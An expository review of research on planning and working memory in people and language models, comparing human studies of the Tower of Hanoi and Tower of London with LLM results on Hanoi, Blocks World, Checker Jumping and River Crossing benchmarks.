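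The samples are also too small to rank the abilities with confidence. Welsh and colleagues (1999) studied how working memory and inhibition contribute to performance on both towers, but they had only 37 students. In a sample that size, if the observed correlation is .40, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from .09 to .64. With 85 students the range is .20 to .57, and with 137 it is .25 to .53. Memory could easily appear to predict scores better than inhibition when the opposite is true.

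### The same puzzle with a harder story

Experiments that vary the memory load can show whether it makes the puzzle hard. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi told as different stories. The versions had the same 27 positions and the same moves between them, so any difference in difficulty had to come from how people understood and remembered the puzzle.

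In the "Monster Move" version, three monsters pass globes to each other. The globes correspond to the disks and the monsters to the pegs. In "Monster Change", each monster keeps its own globe but can change the globe's size, so the monsters correspond to the disks and the three sizes to the pegs. A monster may not change its globe to the same size as a larger monster's globe. This is the usual ban on putting a larger disk on a smaller one, with the order of sizes reversed.

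*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that earlier work had found Monster Change took people about twice as long as Monster Move. The 1985 study included more versions, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

The harder versions require people to imagine more. To check a move in Monster Change, a solver has to imagine the globe's new size and then compare it with another monster's globe. People took longer to judge a single move when they had to imagine more, but these delays were too small to explain the large differences in total solving time.

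Kotovsky and Kushmerick think the rest comes from memory load interfering with planning. Most people made slow, error-prone moves for a long time and ended up as far from the goal as when they started. Then, in the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution, at about the same speed in every version. On this explanation, people can't plan even two moves ahead until they know the rules well, because remembering and checking the rules takes up too much memory.

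The timing of the final moves supports this. The times for the last five moves tended to be long, short, long, short, short, as if people paused to plan a subgoal move together with the move it made possible, and then made both. The first phase had no such pattern.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model with room for about five items in working memory. Rules, imagined objects and places, and subgoals all take up this space, and when the load exceeds five items, each is likely to drop out. An unlearned rule counts as four or five items in Monster Change and three or four in Monster Move, but a learned rule counts as only one.

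The program's choices of moves correlated with people's at an average of .70 across four problems, compared with .44 for a program that moved at random. The memory-limited program also moved indirectly at first and then went quickly to the solution. The fit is impressive, but the researchers chose the memory limit themselves and had data from only 10 to 20 people per problem. They also mention a rival explanation by the psychologist John Anderson, in which people begin with moves that look like progress because planning takes more effort, not because they lack the working memory for it.

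### What happens when the load is lighter

If memory causes the difficulty, the puzzle should become easier when people have less to remember. *Thinking With a Mouse* tested Monster Change and the ordinary three-disk tower, either on paper or on a computer where people could manipulate the pieces directly. People took half as long to solve Monster Change on the computer as on paper.

The benefit may depend on how familiar the story is. *What's the Problem?* compared the standard three-disk tower with a version about exchanging clothes and another about a tea ceremony, which participants knew less about. The same sequence of moves solved all three. The study varied memory load by using a static or a moving display. People did equally well on the tower and the clothing version, but worse on the tea ceremony, where their performance fell further as memory load increased. Practice on the tea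 ceremony, unlike practice on the other two, didn't improve performance on later versions.

A lighter memory load doesn't remove all the difficulty. In *Planning and Problem solving Using the Five disc Tower of London Task*, Ward and Allport (1997) first asked healthy adults to plan a complete solution and then carry it out as fast as possible. Some necessary moves, called subgoal moves, don't put a disk in its final place. Preparation time and errors increased with the number of groups of these moves. Preparation also took longer when there were more competing moves at critical steps.

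In another condition, people could move the disks on the screen while they planned, so the screen kept track of the position for them, but they still had trouble when several moves competed. Ward and Allport conclude that people are limited by the difficulty of evaluating options and choosing one. In *Deconstructing the tower of London*, Carder, Handley and Perfect reduced the demands further by showing people a single move and asking whether it was correct. Like Ward and Allport, they identify alternative moves and conflict resolution as predictors of performance.

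Choosing between moves is much closer to planning than to remembering where the disks are. But it still requires some memory, because the solver has to imagine where each move leads and compare the results. If a display shows the current position, the solver doesn't have to remember it, but still has to remember the positions it has only imagined.

Poor working memory could also explain the errors of the patients with prefrontal damage whom Goel and Grafman studied. Goel, Pullara and Grafman (2001) matched a computer model to healthy people's performance on the Tower of Hanoi, then made the contents of its working memory fade faster. With this change, the model reproduced the patients' poorer performance, including their greater trouble with harder problems. But Donnarumma and colleagues produced a similar pattern in their simulation by giving the program a stronger preference for positions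 that look like the goal. So neither model's fit shows whether the patients forgot their subgoals or chose the wrong ones.

### How a language model keeps track

A language model's own text serves as its working memory. Everything it has read or written stays in its context window, the stretch of text it can use when producing the next token. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, treats the context window as the equivalent of working memory and says that models can plan within it to a limited extent. A move that a model wrote 200 lines earlier is still there unchanged, whereas a person may forget a move within seconds.

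Writing out thoughts helps a model more than talking through a puzzle helps a beginner. In *Can Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud Promote Performance at the Tower of Hanoi*, Blech (2025) found that novices who explained their moves took more time and more moves, which Blech attributes to overloaded working memory. Experts who explained their moves needed fewer of them, but took longer on each move.

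Still, a list of moves doesn't directly show the current position. An entry such as "[3, 0, 2]" gives one disk's new peg, but not where the other disks are. Working out the current position from earlier moves is called state tracking. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to find the latest entry for each disk, which gives its current peg. A disk with no entry is still on its starting peg.

The positions of larger disks are harder to look up because those disks move less often. In the shortest eight-disk solution, disk 7 moves only at moves 64 and 192. Just before move 192, the latest entry for disk 7 is 128 moves back, or about 1,300 tokens in Apple's format. The earlier moves contain all the information, but the model has to find the right entry among many similar ones. Writing down the full position after each move can make this easier, though it makes the answer longer.

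### When an environment supplies the position

In the move-by-move experiment described earlier, Su and colleagues tested whether trouble with state tracking was hiding the models' ability to reason. They expected that if models could reason well but lost track of the disks, their moves would be close to optimal once a program kept track for them.

They first had models write out complete solutions for towers of up to eight disks. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking, DeepSeek V3.1, and its reasoning counterpart, R1. The budget was 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut short. The reasoning models did better than the non-reasoning models, but every model's accuracy fell sharply as disks were added.

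The two ordinary models then used the interface. The prompt gave the rules, the starting position, the goal and a worked three-disk example. At each turn, the model moved a disk by calling a function and could write a justification. It then received the new position and the full history of its moves. It could end the game when it thought it had reached the goal.

The models' performance collapsed earlier with the interface than without it, and they often went in loops. On eight-disk towers, they repeated, about 40 per cent of the time, a sequence they had already tried.

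Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect solver and a random one, on a scale from 0 for identical choices to 1 for no overlap. As the towers grew, the models moved further from both, which means they were increasingly settling on particular wrong moves. Distance from the random solver alone wouldn't show this, because a perfect solver also differs from a random one, by about 0.46 when there are three legal moves and only one is best.

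The researchers conclude that the models were following likely patterns instead of reasoning. They suggest that the complete-solution test may even overstate the models' ability, because a model can recall a memorized solution. Recall would explain why the models did worse with the interface, but so would several features of the interface itself.

A model that is given the current position doesn't have to track the state, but it still has to work out the subgoals. It can do so from the position, as a person can from the pegs, but only if it has a method. These models had no separate thinking phase for this, although they could write justifications. The growing history also contained many old positions alongside the current one. A person looking at real pegs sees only the current position, and MAKER's prompts also left out the old ones.

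The worked example may have misled the models too. Its first move puts the smallest disk on the goal peg, which is wrong for a tower with an even number of disks. Su and colleagues did not test whether the models copied that move, and they ran each condition only once, so we can't tell how much any of these features contributed.

The loops are harder to explain by a lack of storage. Kotovsky and Kushmerick gave their model of human solvers a small, unreliable record of recent moves, and it tried something else when it began to repeat itself. Claude and DeepSeek went in circles even with a complete record of their moves, so they had the information to notice the repetition but did not use it well.

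### Good memory, poor control

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found a similar gap with standard psychological tests. They gave six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families several tests of working memory and two of other executive functions. They compared the models' scores with typical human scores from earlier research:

| Test | Models' accuracy | Typical human accuracy |
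|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | About 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | About 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | About 53% |
| Say whether an item matches the one three turns back | 67–85% | About 75% |
| Sort cards by a hidden rule that changes | 12–32% | 77% |
| Identify the middle letter among conflicting letters | About 40–60% | 93–96% |

The models far exceeded people at simple storage, but their advantage shrank when they had to rearrange or update what they had stored. On the last two tests, they did much worse than people. The models usually answered correctly when the surrounding letters pointed to the right answer, but did no better than chance when those letters conflicted with it.

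Card sorting gives the clearest evidence that storage wasn't the main problem. The hidden rule was to sort by number, colour or shape, and it changed every 10 to 15 turns. In one version, De Langis and colleagues told the models to keep the same rule after a correct answer and switch after a wrong one. A model following this advice needs to remember only the previous turn, and should be right more than 80 per cent of the time. The best score was 52 per cent, even with the advice set out under clear headings.

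A similar weakness appeared in the Stroop task, in which the solver must name the colour of a word's letters and ignore the word itself. According to Neuroscience News, GPT-4o was 91 per cent accurate on very short lists but only 15 per cent on lists of 40 words. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also failed almost completely on longer lists.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view in *Position* that models show little inhibition because they don't need it until they have a memory that lasts beyond the context window. The letter test requires a model to ignore distracting letters, even though the test fits into one short prompt.

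Reasoning fixed the weakness on conflicting-letter problems but not the one on card sorting. A reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 91 per cent of the conflicting-letter problems correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary version, and a larger Qwen model improved from 64 to 98.5 per cent. On card sorting, the Llama reasoning model did no better than the ordinary one. A Qwen reasoning model reached 53 per cent at best, and it often did not finish its chain of thought within 30,000 tokens.

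None of these tests was a tower task, and de Langis and colleagues used models that were small or old by the standards of late 2026. But their results fit what happened when Su and colleagues supplied the position. In both cases, models had the relevant information in their text and failed to act on it.

### Does removing the memory load help?

Reducing the memory load helps people most when the rules are unfamiliar or awkward. People solved a disguised puzzle in half the time when they could manipulate it directly, and a lower memory load helped with the tea ceremony version but apparently not with the familiar ones. When Ward and Allport let people move the disks while planning, the remaining difficulty was in choosing between moves. A tower task with a visible position and well-practised rules is therefore a better test of planning than one people have to do in their heads, though it still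 measures some memory.

In the only direct test, language models performed worse when they were given the position alone. MAKER also supplied the position and completed a 20-disk tower, but its prompt contained a rule for choosing each move. This suggests that the models' main difficulty was choosing moves rather than remembering the position. That could be a failure of planning, but Su and colleagues did not test the reasoning versions with the interface. A fairer test would give a reasoning model only the current position, without the procedure, and let it think before each move. If it still kept returning to earlier positions, memory load would be a poor explanation for the collapse.

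## Does solving the puzzle require planning or only a known strategy?

A model that saw the current position and chose every move correctly might still not be planning, because anyone can solve the standard Tower of Hanoi by following a rule, without knowing the purpose of any move.

### A solution without foresight

The simplest such rule is the one Meyerson and colleagues gave their model: cycle the smallest disk on odd turns, and make the only legal move that leaves it in place on even turns. With three disks, the cycle runs from A to C to B and back to A:

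| Turn | Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cycle disk 1 to C | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | Only other move: disk 2 to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Cycle disk 1 to B | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | Only other move: disk 3 to C | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Cycle disk 1 to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | Only other move: disk 2 to C | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | Cycle disk 1 to C | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

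Even turns never involve a choice. Nothing can go on disk 1, so the move must be between the other two pegs, and only the smaller of their top disks can go onto the larger. If one of those pegs is empty, the disk on the other moves there. The goal-subgoal conflict at move 3 requires no planning either, because the cycle takes disk 1 off C anyway.

A solver could produce all 255 moves of the perfect eight-disk solution by arithmetic, without seeing the pegs. Disk 2 moves on turns 2, 6, 10 and so on, and disk 3 on turns 4, 12, 20 and so on. In general, the number of the disk that moves on turn t is one more than the number of times 2 divides t. The largest disk moves from A to C, and each smaller disk cycles in the opposite direction to the next larger one. On turn 200, for example, disk 4 moves because 2 divides 200 three times. This is its thirteenth move, after turns 8, 24, 40 and so on.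 Disk 4 cycles from A to C to B, so its first twelve moves bring it back to A and the thirteenth takes it to C.

### The strategies people use

Herbert Simon analysed the ways of solving the tower in 1975. According to Goldwater (2010), in *Models of Problem Solving*, he described a strategy of breaking the problem into smaller towers, now usually called goal recursion, and two simpler strategies that move single disks in response to what the solver sees on the pegs. The last was learning the moves by rote. The cycling rule is a further kind, a move pattern. These strategies make very different demands:

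| Strategy | What the solver must remember | Foresight needed | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal recursion | Unfinished goals, up to one per disk | Works back from the largest disk to the next move | Any start, if the goal is a full stack |
| Perceptual | Little, if the pegs are in view | Depends on how far the solver traces what blocks a disk | Varies; the best version works from any start |
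| Move pattern | The direction of the cycle and whether disk 1 moved last | None | Only from one full stack to another |
| Rote | Every move | None | Only the puzzle learned |

Whether goal recursion involves planning depends partly on whether the solver worked out the strategy or remembered it. It is the strategy that looks most like planning, because the solver chooses the next move based on what must happen much later. But someone who has learned it as a procedure no longer has to compare possible moves.

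People can work out the strategy quickly. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Simon analysed what one woman said aloud as she attempted a five-disk tower four times. At first she showed little sign of a strategy, though she avoided undoing moves or moving the same disk twice in a row, and never put the smallest disk back on the peg it had just left. By her third attempt she set subgoals for particular disks, and by the fourth she set them for whole stacks. Goldwater notes that she mentioned subgoals more often as she gained experience.

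A beginner who strictly followed her early habits could get a perfect score with one lucky guess and no planning. The habits force the solver into the cycling rule, which leaves no decisions after the first move. If that move happened to be right, the tower would reach the goal peg in 31 moves, the fewest possible; otherwise, the whole tower would end up on the other peg.

The position of errors can help show which strategy someone is using. Welsh, Cicerello and colleagues (1995), in *Error and Temporal Patterns in Tower of Hanoi Performance*, gave 37 adults a 15-move problem and found that most errors came at moves 1, 5 and 9. They suggest that unhelpful rules of thumb may be the cause. In the standard four-disk tower, which also takes 15 moves, the solver starts moving the two smallest disks as a pair at these moves and has to choose where to put them. Someone following the cycling rule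 would find these moves no harder than moves 3, 7 and 11, so most of these adults were probably not using it.

### What amnesic patients showed

Amnesia researchers wanted to use the tower to measure the gradual learning of a skill. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking, had learned skills such as reading mirror writing as well as healthy people did, and Butters and colleagues (1985) expected the same on the tower. According to the review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome*, six amnesic patients, five of them with Korsakoff's syndrome, improved less than healthy people on a five-block version over two days.

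Butters and colleagues blamed the patients' difficulty on the problem-solving part of the puzzle, not on a loss of the ability to learn skills, according to another review, *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*. A later study is consistent with this explanation: a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome learned the three-disk puzzle in about the same time as ten healthy people. But the study included only one patient and used a much easier puzzle, so it can't settle the question.

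*The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia* (Winter, Broman and colleagues, 2001) describes a patient, MS, who learned normally within each day's session but poorly from one day to the next. MS later solved the puzzle by spontaneously using the odd–even rule, which a person can state in words. Winter and colleagues conclude that MS had been looking for such rules all along and forgetting them overnight. They consider any task that a rule can solve unsuitable for testing skill learning.

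A test of planning has the same weakness. MS may have reasoned well to find the rule, but once someone knows a rule, a good score is not evidence that they reasoned their way to it.

### Giving models the algorithm

If a model fails because it can't find a strategy, giving it one should help. Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the recursive Hanoi algorithm to their usual prompt and told the models they could use it as a scratchpad. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

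The Apple team found this surprising, because devising a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out. They concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps and checking them. Critics explain it more simply, arguing that the models had already learned the algorithm, so the prompt added no new information.

Both explanations fit the Hanoi result, and in both the models' difficulty was carrying out the procedure. If the models used the pseudocode, they had nothing left to plan. They probably had little to plan in the main test either if they already knew the procedure. Apple's experiment therefore makes it harder to interpret the Hanoi collapse as a failure of planning.

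To answer this criticism, Shojaee and colleagues later repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a puzzle they thought less familiar. Giving the models pseudocode made no meaningful difference there either. This reply is weaker than it would be if the models had received a comparable algorithm. The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a search that tries each legal move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. It calls a routine named TryMove but doesn't explain how the routine works, except to note that it should check the rules.

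The Hanoi algorithm specifies the next move, but the Checker Jumping pseudocode requires the solver to search for it. Even with two checkers of each colour, where the shortest solution takes eight moves, a solver following the pseudocode in the order given makes 14 forward moves, six of which lead into dead ends. The solver must also remember where to resume after each dead end. The Checker Jumping result therefore can't show that models fail when they only have to carry out prescribed steps.

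*LEAD* gave the model a more useful strategy for Checker Jumping, which was to choose any legal move that avoids three patterns that make the puzzle impossible to finish. With this strategy, and a method that combined many short predictions, GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The accuracy of the models Apple tested collapsed at about four checkers of each colour. However, the newer model used many separate calls, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the strategy.

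The remaining errors were often mistakes in recording the board rather than in planning. When OpenAI's o4-mini failed on Checker Jumping, it had usually chosen the right move but written the new board incorrectly. It tended to drop a red checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. On the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors were mostly wrong moves, even with the strategy in the prompt.

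### Asking for a program instead

Opus and Lawsen tried to separate knowing the solution from writing it out. They asked models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Their comment does not report the number of trials, and the sample was small.

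Critics think the models understood the puzzle and Apple had measured their ability to type out 32,767 moves. The result shows that a model can produce a correct general method without listing the moves. But 15 disks are no harder than three in this test, because the same short function works for any number of disks.

The function that solves the Tower of Hanoi is also one of the best known in programming, so a model could have recalled it, as Shojaee and colleagues argued when they defended the ban on tools. But if the models could recall the algorithm, their Tower of Hanoi scores in Shojaee and colleagues' own test, whether high or low, are weak evidence of whether they can plan.

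Better scores on the standard puzzle don't show whether a model is planning or using a known strategy. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini was told to use as few moves as possible and solved 73 per cent of a sample of Hanoi problems without help from other software. The study presents this as evidence against the claim that language models can't solve hard towers, and it is, but the model may have been applying a strategy it had learned in training.

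### Blocks World in disguise

Kambhampati proposed a renaming test that makes recall less useful by changing the names in a problem but not its rules. He, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues ran it on Blocks World, and some early language models solved none of the renamed problems. The original set is fairly easy by current standards, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. A search found no scores on it for recent models.

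The closest newer test is much harder. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight families, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave models each problem with normal names and again with random strings in place of the names. The models had no tools, and any valid plan counted. The 2026 revision gives these scores:

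| Solver | All 360: normal | All 360: disguised | 45 Blocks World: normal | 45 Blocks World: disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the Apple study, did very badly on Blocks World without the familiar words. This supports Kambhampati's suspicion about models of that generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped much less, so its success can't depend mainly on familiar wording.

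Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it consistently recognized four of the disguised families, including Blocks World and Sokoban, but never the other four. With the disguise, the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognized families and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger on the families it didn't recognize.

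A model can solve even a disguised problem with a simple strategy. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal stacks from the bottom up. This strategy takes at most two moves per block and doesn't require comparing plans. It usually wastes moves, but the test accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Opus and Lawsen point out that no known method for doing so stays fast as the number of blocks grows.

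Solving Sokoban is better evidence of planning, because no comparably simple strategy will solve it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about a third of the levels, 15 of the 45 normal ones and 14 of the disguised ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved ten normal levels and no disguised ones. Knowing that a puzzle is Sokoban isn't enough to solve a newly generated level, so Gemini probably did some planning on the ones it solved.

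In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocks World problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, but as more names were replaced, more of its actions broke the rules or were badly written. Using a name that was not in the renamed problem also counted as a failure. Some of the drop may therefore reflect difficulty with strange names rather than with planning.

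Disguising the puzzle can also slow people, who took up to 16 times as long to solve some disguised versions of the three-disk tower. A lower score on a disguised version shows that wording affects the solver's performance, but not that the solver was only repeating a memorized solution.

### The Tower of London as text

Recall is also less useful in the Tower of London, because no single pattern of moves solves every problem. In an October 2025 conference paper, *Analiza kognitivnih zmogljivosti LLM*, Žužek gave five models a text version of the puzzle. Its first peg holds up to three balls, its second two and its third one. One five-move problem started with the red ball on top of the green ball on the first peg, the blue ball on the second and the third peg empty. The goal was to have all three balls on the first peg, with red at the bottom, green in the middle and blue on top.

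Moving blue to the first peg at once would put it on top of red and green, which both have to come off, though the move looks like progress because blue has to end there. One shortest solution moves red to the third peg and green on top of blue, then brings red, green and blue back to the first peg in that order. A solver has to choose the first move with the later ones in mind, or know a rule that has the same effect.

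Each model made 21 attempts across seven problems that needed two to seven moves. Only shortest solutions counted:

| Model | Attempts solved, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 |
| Qwen 235B-A22B | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 |
| Mistral 12B | 7 |

No model solved the seven-move problem, which Žužek takes as a sign of weak long-range planning. A random slip should rarely spoil an answer that short, so this failure is harder to dismiss than one at move 100 of a tall tower. But this is only one problem, and a valid eight-move answer would also have scored zero. If each model tried each problem three times, Grok solved 17 of its 18 attempts at the other six problems, so the seven-move failure may reflect that particular problem more than a general limit.

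The paper also reports that the average score, 57 per cent, was significantly above 50 per cent. But the test statistic it gives, 11.92, fits a comparison with zero. The statistic for a comparison with 50 per cent would be about 1.5, which is not significant. The tests date from April 2025, and Žužek acknowledges that newer models had already overtaken the ones tested.

### Telling a strategy from planning

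Changing the starting position would expose a solver that knows only the move pattern. Suppose disks 1 and 2 are already on C and disk 3 is on A. The cycling rule moves disk 1 to B, disk 2 to A and disk 1 to A. This puts the whole tower back on A, where the rule fails because it must next move another disk and only disk 1 can move. Goal recursion solves the same position in seven moves. A model that solved tall standard towers but failed on irregular starts needing fewer moves would probably be relying on a memorized pattern.

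Success on irregular starts would be harder to interpret, because goal recursion can handle them without new planning. A better test would use short, new puzzles with unfamiliar rules, require the shortest solution, and include moves that look helpful but aren't. The model would try some puzzles with a working strategy in the prompt and others without one. If it succeeded only with the strategy, it could carry out the moves but not find them, which would point to a weakness in planning. If it failed in both cases, the obstacle would more likely be execution or understanding the rules. Success without the strategy, on puzzles that no familiar procedure solves, would be good evidence that the model had worked out the moves itself.

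## Does a larger puzzle demand more planning?

To grade puzzles by difficulty, psychologists often count the minimum moves, and AI researchers usually raise N. A bigger number doesn't always mean a harder problem, even when the puzzle has only three balls, though both practices assume it does.

### Problems with the same number of moves

McKinlay, Kaller and colleagues (2008), in *Planning in Parkinson’s disease*, tested the assumption on 30 people with mild to moderate Parkinson's disease and 30 healthy people of similar age and estimated earlier intelligence. Everyone attempted Tower of London problems on a touch screen that showed the minimum number of moves and prompted them to plan before starting. Only solutions that used the minimum number of moves counted as correct.

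In the first part, the goal was always a single stack of three balls, and the problems took three, four or five moves:

| Group | Three moves | Four moves | Five moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 100% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| People with Parkinson's disease | 98.9% | 93.4% | 91.2% |

The two groups did about equally well, and five-move problems were no harder than four-move ones. Scores this high could hide a small difference between the groups, but the patients could clearly handle five moves when the problem was well structured.

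In the second part, every problem took five moves, and McKinlay and colleagues varied two features of the problems' structure. The first, search depth, is the number of subgoal moves before the first ball can go to its final place. The second, goal hierarchy, is how clearly the goal arrangement shows the order in which the balls must reach their places.

Both features show up when we compare Žužek's five-move problem, described earlier, with another that begins from the same position: red on green on the first peg, blue on the second, and the third empty. Žužek's goal is a stack on the first peg, with red at the bottom, green in the middle and blue on top. The other goal has one ball on each peg, with blue on the first, red on the second and green on the third. Each takes five moves:

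| Move | Goal: one stack | Goal: one ball on each peg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red to peg 3 (subgoal move) | Blue to peg 3 (subgoal move) |
| 2 | Green to peg 2 (subgoal move) | Red to peg 2 (final place) |
| 3 | Red to peg 1 (final place) | Green to peg 2 (subgoal move) |
| 4 | Green to peg 1 (final place) | Blue to peg 1 (final place) |
| 5 | Blue to peg 1 (final place) | Green to peg 3 (final place) |

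The stack is harder as measured by search depth, which is two for the stack and one for the flat arrangement. But the stack makes the order obvious, because the bottom ball has to go in first. The flat goal doesn't show that red must reach its final position first, and the solution begins by putting blue on the peg that green needs.

Greater search depth made problems harder for patients and healthy people to about the same extent, but an unclear order lowered only the patients' accuracy. The groups' averages over the five-move problems did not differ significantly, so a clinician who looked only at total scores would have missed the patients' difficulty.

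The evidence for this selective difficulty is moderate. The groups differed in how much goal order mattered (p = .034), but this comparison used four kinds of problem. The Tower of London also lacks some combinations of search depth and goal shape, so McKinlay and colleagues couldn't vary the two features independently.

They suggest that a deeper search mostly requires holding a sequence in memory, which people can still do at this stage of Parkinson's disease, while an unclear order requires people to organize the subgoals without a cue. They admit that a deeper search also requires more looking ahead. If so, it is surprising that search depth did not affect the patients more.

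A third feature, a tempting detour, had an even bigger effect. The detour gets the first ball into place as quickly as the shortest solution does but requires extra moves later. McKinlay and colleagues compared problems with and without a detour, all of which needed at least five moves, had a search depth of two and ended in a stack. The problems with a detour were much harder, equally so for both groups. People had probably begun moving as soon as they saw how to place one ball, without checking the rest of the route. This is a failure to plan ahead, and the minimum number of moves doesn't predict where it will occur.

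### Choosing the problems

McKinlay and colleagues built on earlier work about how to choose tower problems. They credit *The Tower of London spatial problem-solving task* (Berg and Byrd, 2002) with the suggestion that the features of individual problems can raise or lower the demand for planning, and they use its notation for start and goal positions. *The impact of problem structure on planning* (Kaller, Unterrainer and colleagues, 2004) is their source for the two main patterns of subgoal moves, the idea of an unclear goal order, and the definition of a detour.

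This approach lets testers change the colours without changing the problem's structure. Three colours have six possible orders, so the 1,260 problems in the Tower of London reduce to 210 different structures. A tester can present the same structure several times in different colours, which makes it harder for people to recognize. Testers can also compare different structures that take the same number of moves.

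Apple's Tower of Hanoi test had only one problem for each number of disks. An eight-disk puzzle has about 43 million combinations of starting and goal positions, and each model attempted only one of them, 25 times. The other three puzzles also followed a fixed pattern at each size.

Repeated attempts show how reliably a model solves a particular problem, but they are weak evidence about other problems of the same size. If McKinlay and colleagues had given everyone a single five-move problem 25 times, they might have found that patients plan normally or badly, depending on which problem they chose. More attempts would not have corrected this.

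### What grows when N grows

The standard Tower of Hanoi always ends in a full stack, the kind of goal that makes the order for placing the disks clearest. But search depth grows quickly with the number of disks. The largest disk reaches its final place first, after 15 other moves in a five-disk puzzle and 127 in an eight-disk puzzle.

How much planning an extra disk demands depends on what the solver already knows. A solver who had to trace the moves in advance would need far more foresight for eight disks than for five, but one who knows the cycling rule needs none in either case.

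Blocks World gets harder in a different way, because there are many more arrangements to consider as N grows. The blocks start in two stacks with one spare space. Apple's original prompt also asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Opus and Lawsen object that a model following the prompt was attempting a much harder problem than the one the researchers scored.

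Apple's four-block puzzle shows the difference. Block B starts on A, and D starts on C. The goal is a single stack in A's original position, with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. The obvious start is to move B and then A to the spare space, which leads to a solution in eight moves. But A is then on top of B, although B has to leave first. The shortest solution takes seven moves:

1. B onto D
2. A to the spare space
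3. B onto A
4. D to the empty first position
5. B onto D
6. C onto B
7. A onto C

Moving B twice at the start leaves it on top when it is needed, though the moves look wasteful. A solver that doesn't notice this can still find a valid answer, but not the shortest one.

The revised version of the Apple paper omits the word "minimum" from the prompt, so the objection applies only to the earlier wording. The word also appeared in the original Checker Jumping prompt, but it made no difference there because all complete solutions are the same length. Checkers can't move backwards, and each red checker has to pass each blue one with exactly one jump, so every complete solution has N² jumps and 2N slides.

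DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than half of Apple's four-block puzzles, and their length can't explain why. They take seven moves, and at its error rate on the eight-disk tower, the model should have completed that many about 95 per cent of the time.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* gives more evidence that a puzzle's structure matters. The study trained two small language models on versions of Apple's four puzzles with N from 1 to 7, then tested them with N from 8 to 10. The better model solved 81 per cent of the larger Blocks World puzzles, and its accuracy fell gradually from 84 per cent at eight blocks to 75 per cent at ten. Neither model solved any River Crossing puzzles, even at the sizes used in training.

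In the smaller puzzles, River Crossing solutions were shorter, averaging about 3.5 moves compared with nearly six in Blocks World. The study suggests that the difference between the two puzzles lies in how much a solver has to check. To move a block, a solver only has to check the tops of the stacks, but a boat trip is legal only if everyone on both banks and in the boat is safe.

The models were tiny by current standards and learned to predict each position from the previous one, so their failures may not carry over to reasoning models. Their complete failure on the Tower of Hanoi with more than one disk is even harder to interpret, because the study had only 42 Hanoi puzzles with up to seven disks, compared with 549 Blocks World puzzles, and the Hanoi solutions were much longer.

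Utsho and colleagues also define difficulty differently for each puzzle. A higher level means more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, denser constraints in Boolean satisfiability and more scrambling turns in Rubik's Cube.

### Why six pairs cannot cross

The dispute over puzzle size became sharpest over River Crossing, because some of Apple's larger puzzles were impossible. Apple's puzzle about actors and agents is a new version of one about couples that dates from around 800. Efimova (2018) proves in *River Crossing Problems* that three pairs can cross in a boat that holds two, four or five pairs need a boat that holds three, and six or more need a boat that holds four.

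The reason is the safety rule, which says an actor can't be with other agents unless their own agent is there. When there are agents on both banks, every actor is with an agent and so needs their own, which means each bank can hold only complete pairs. Six agents can't cross together in a boat for three, so at some point there must be agents on both banks.

With a boat for three, at most three agents can join their actors on the far bank at first. Someone then has to bring the boat back. Sending all three agents back would undo the last crossing. Any other safe return takes one complete pair and leaves two pairs across. After that, one pair can cross and one pair can return repeatedly without making progress.

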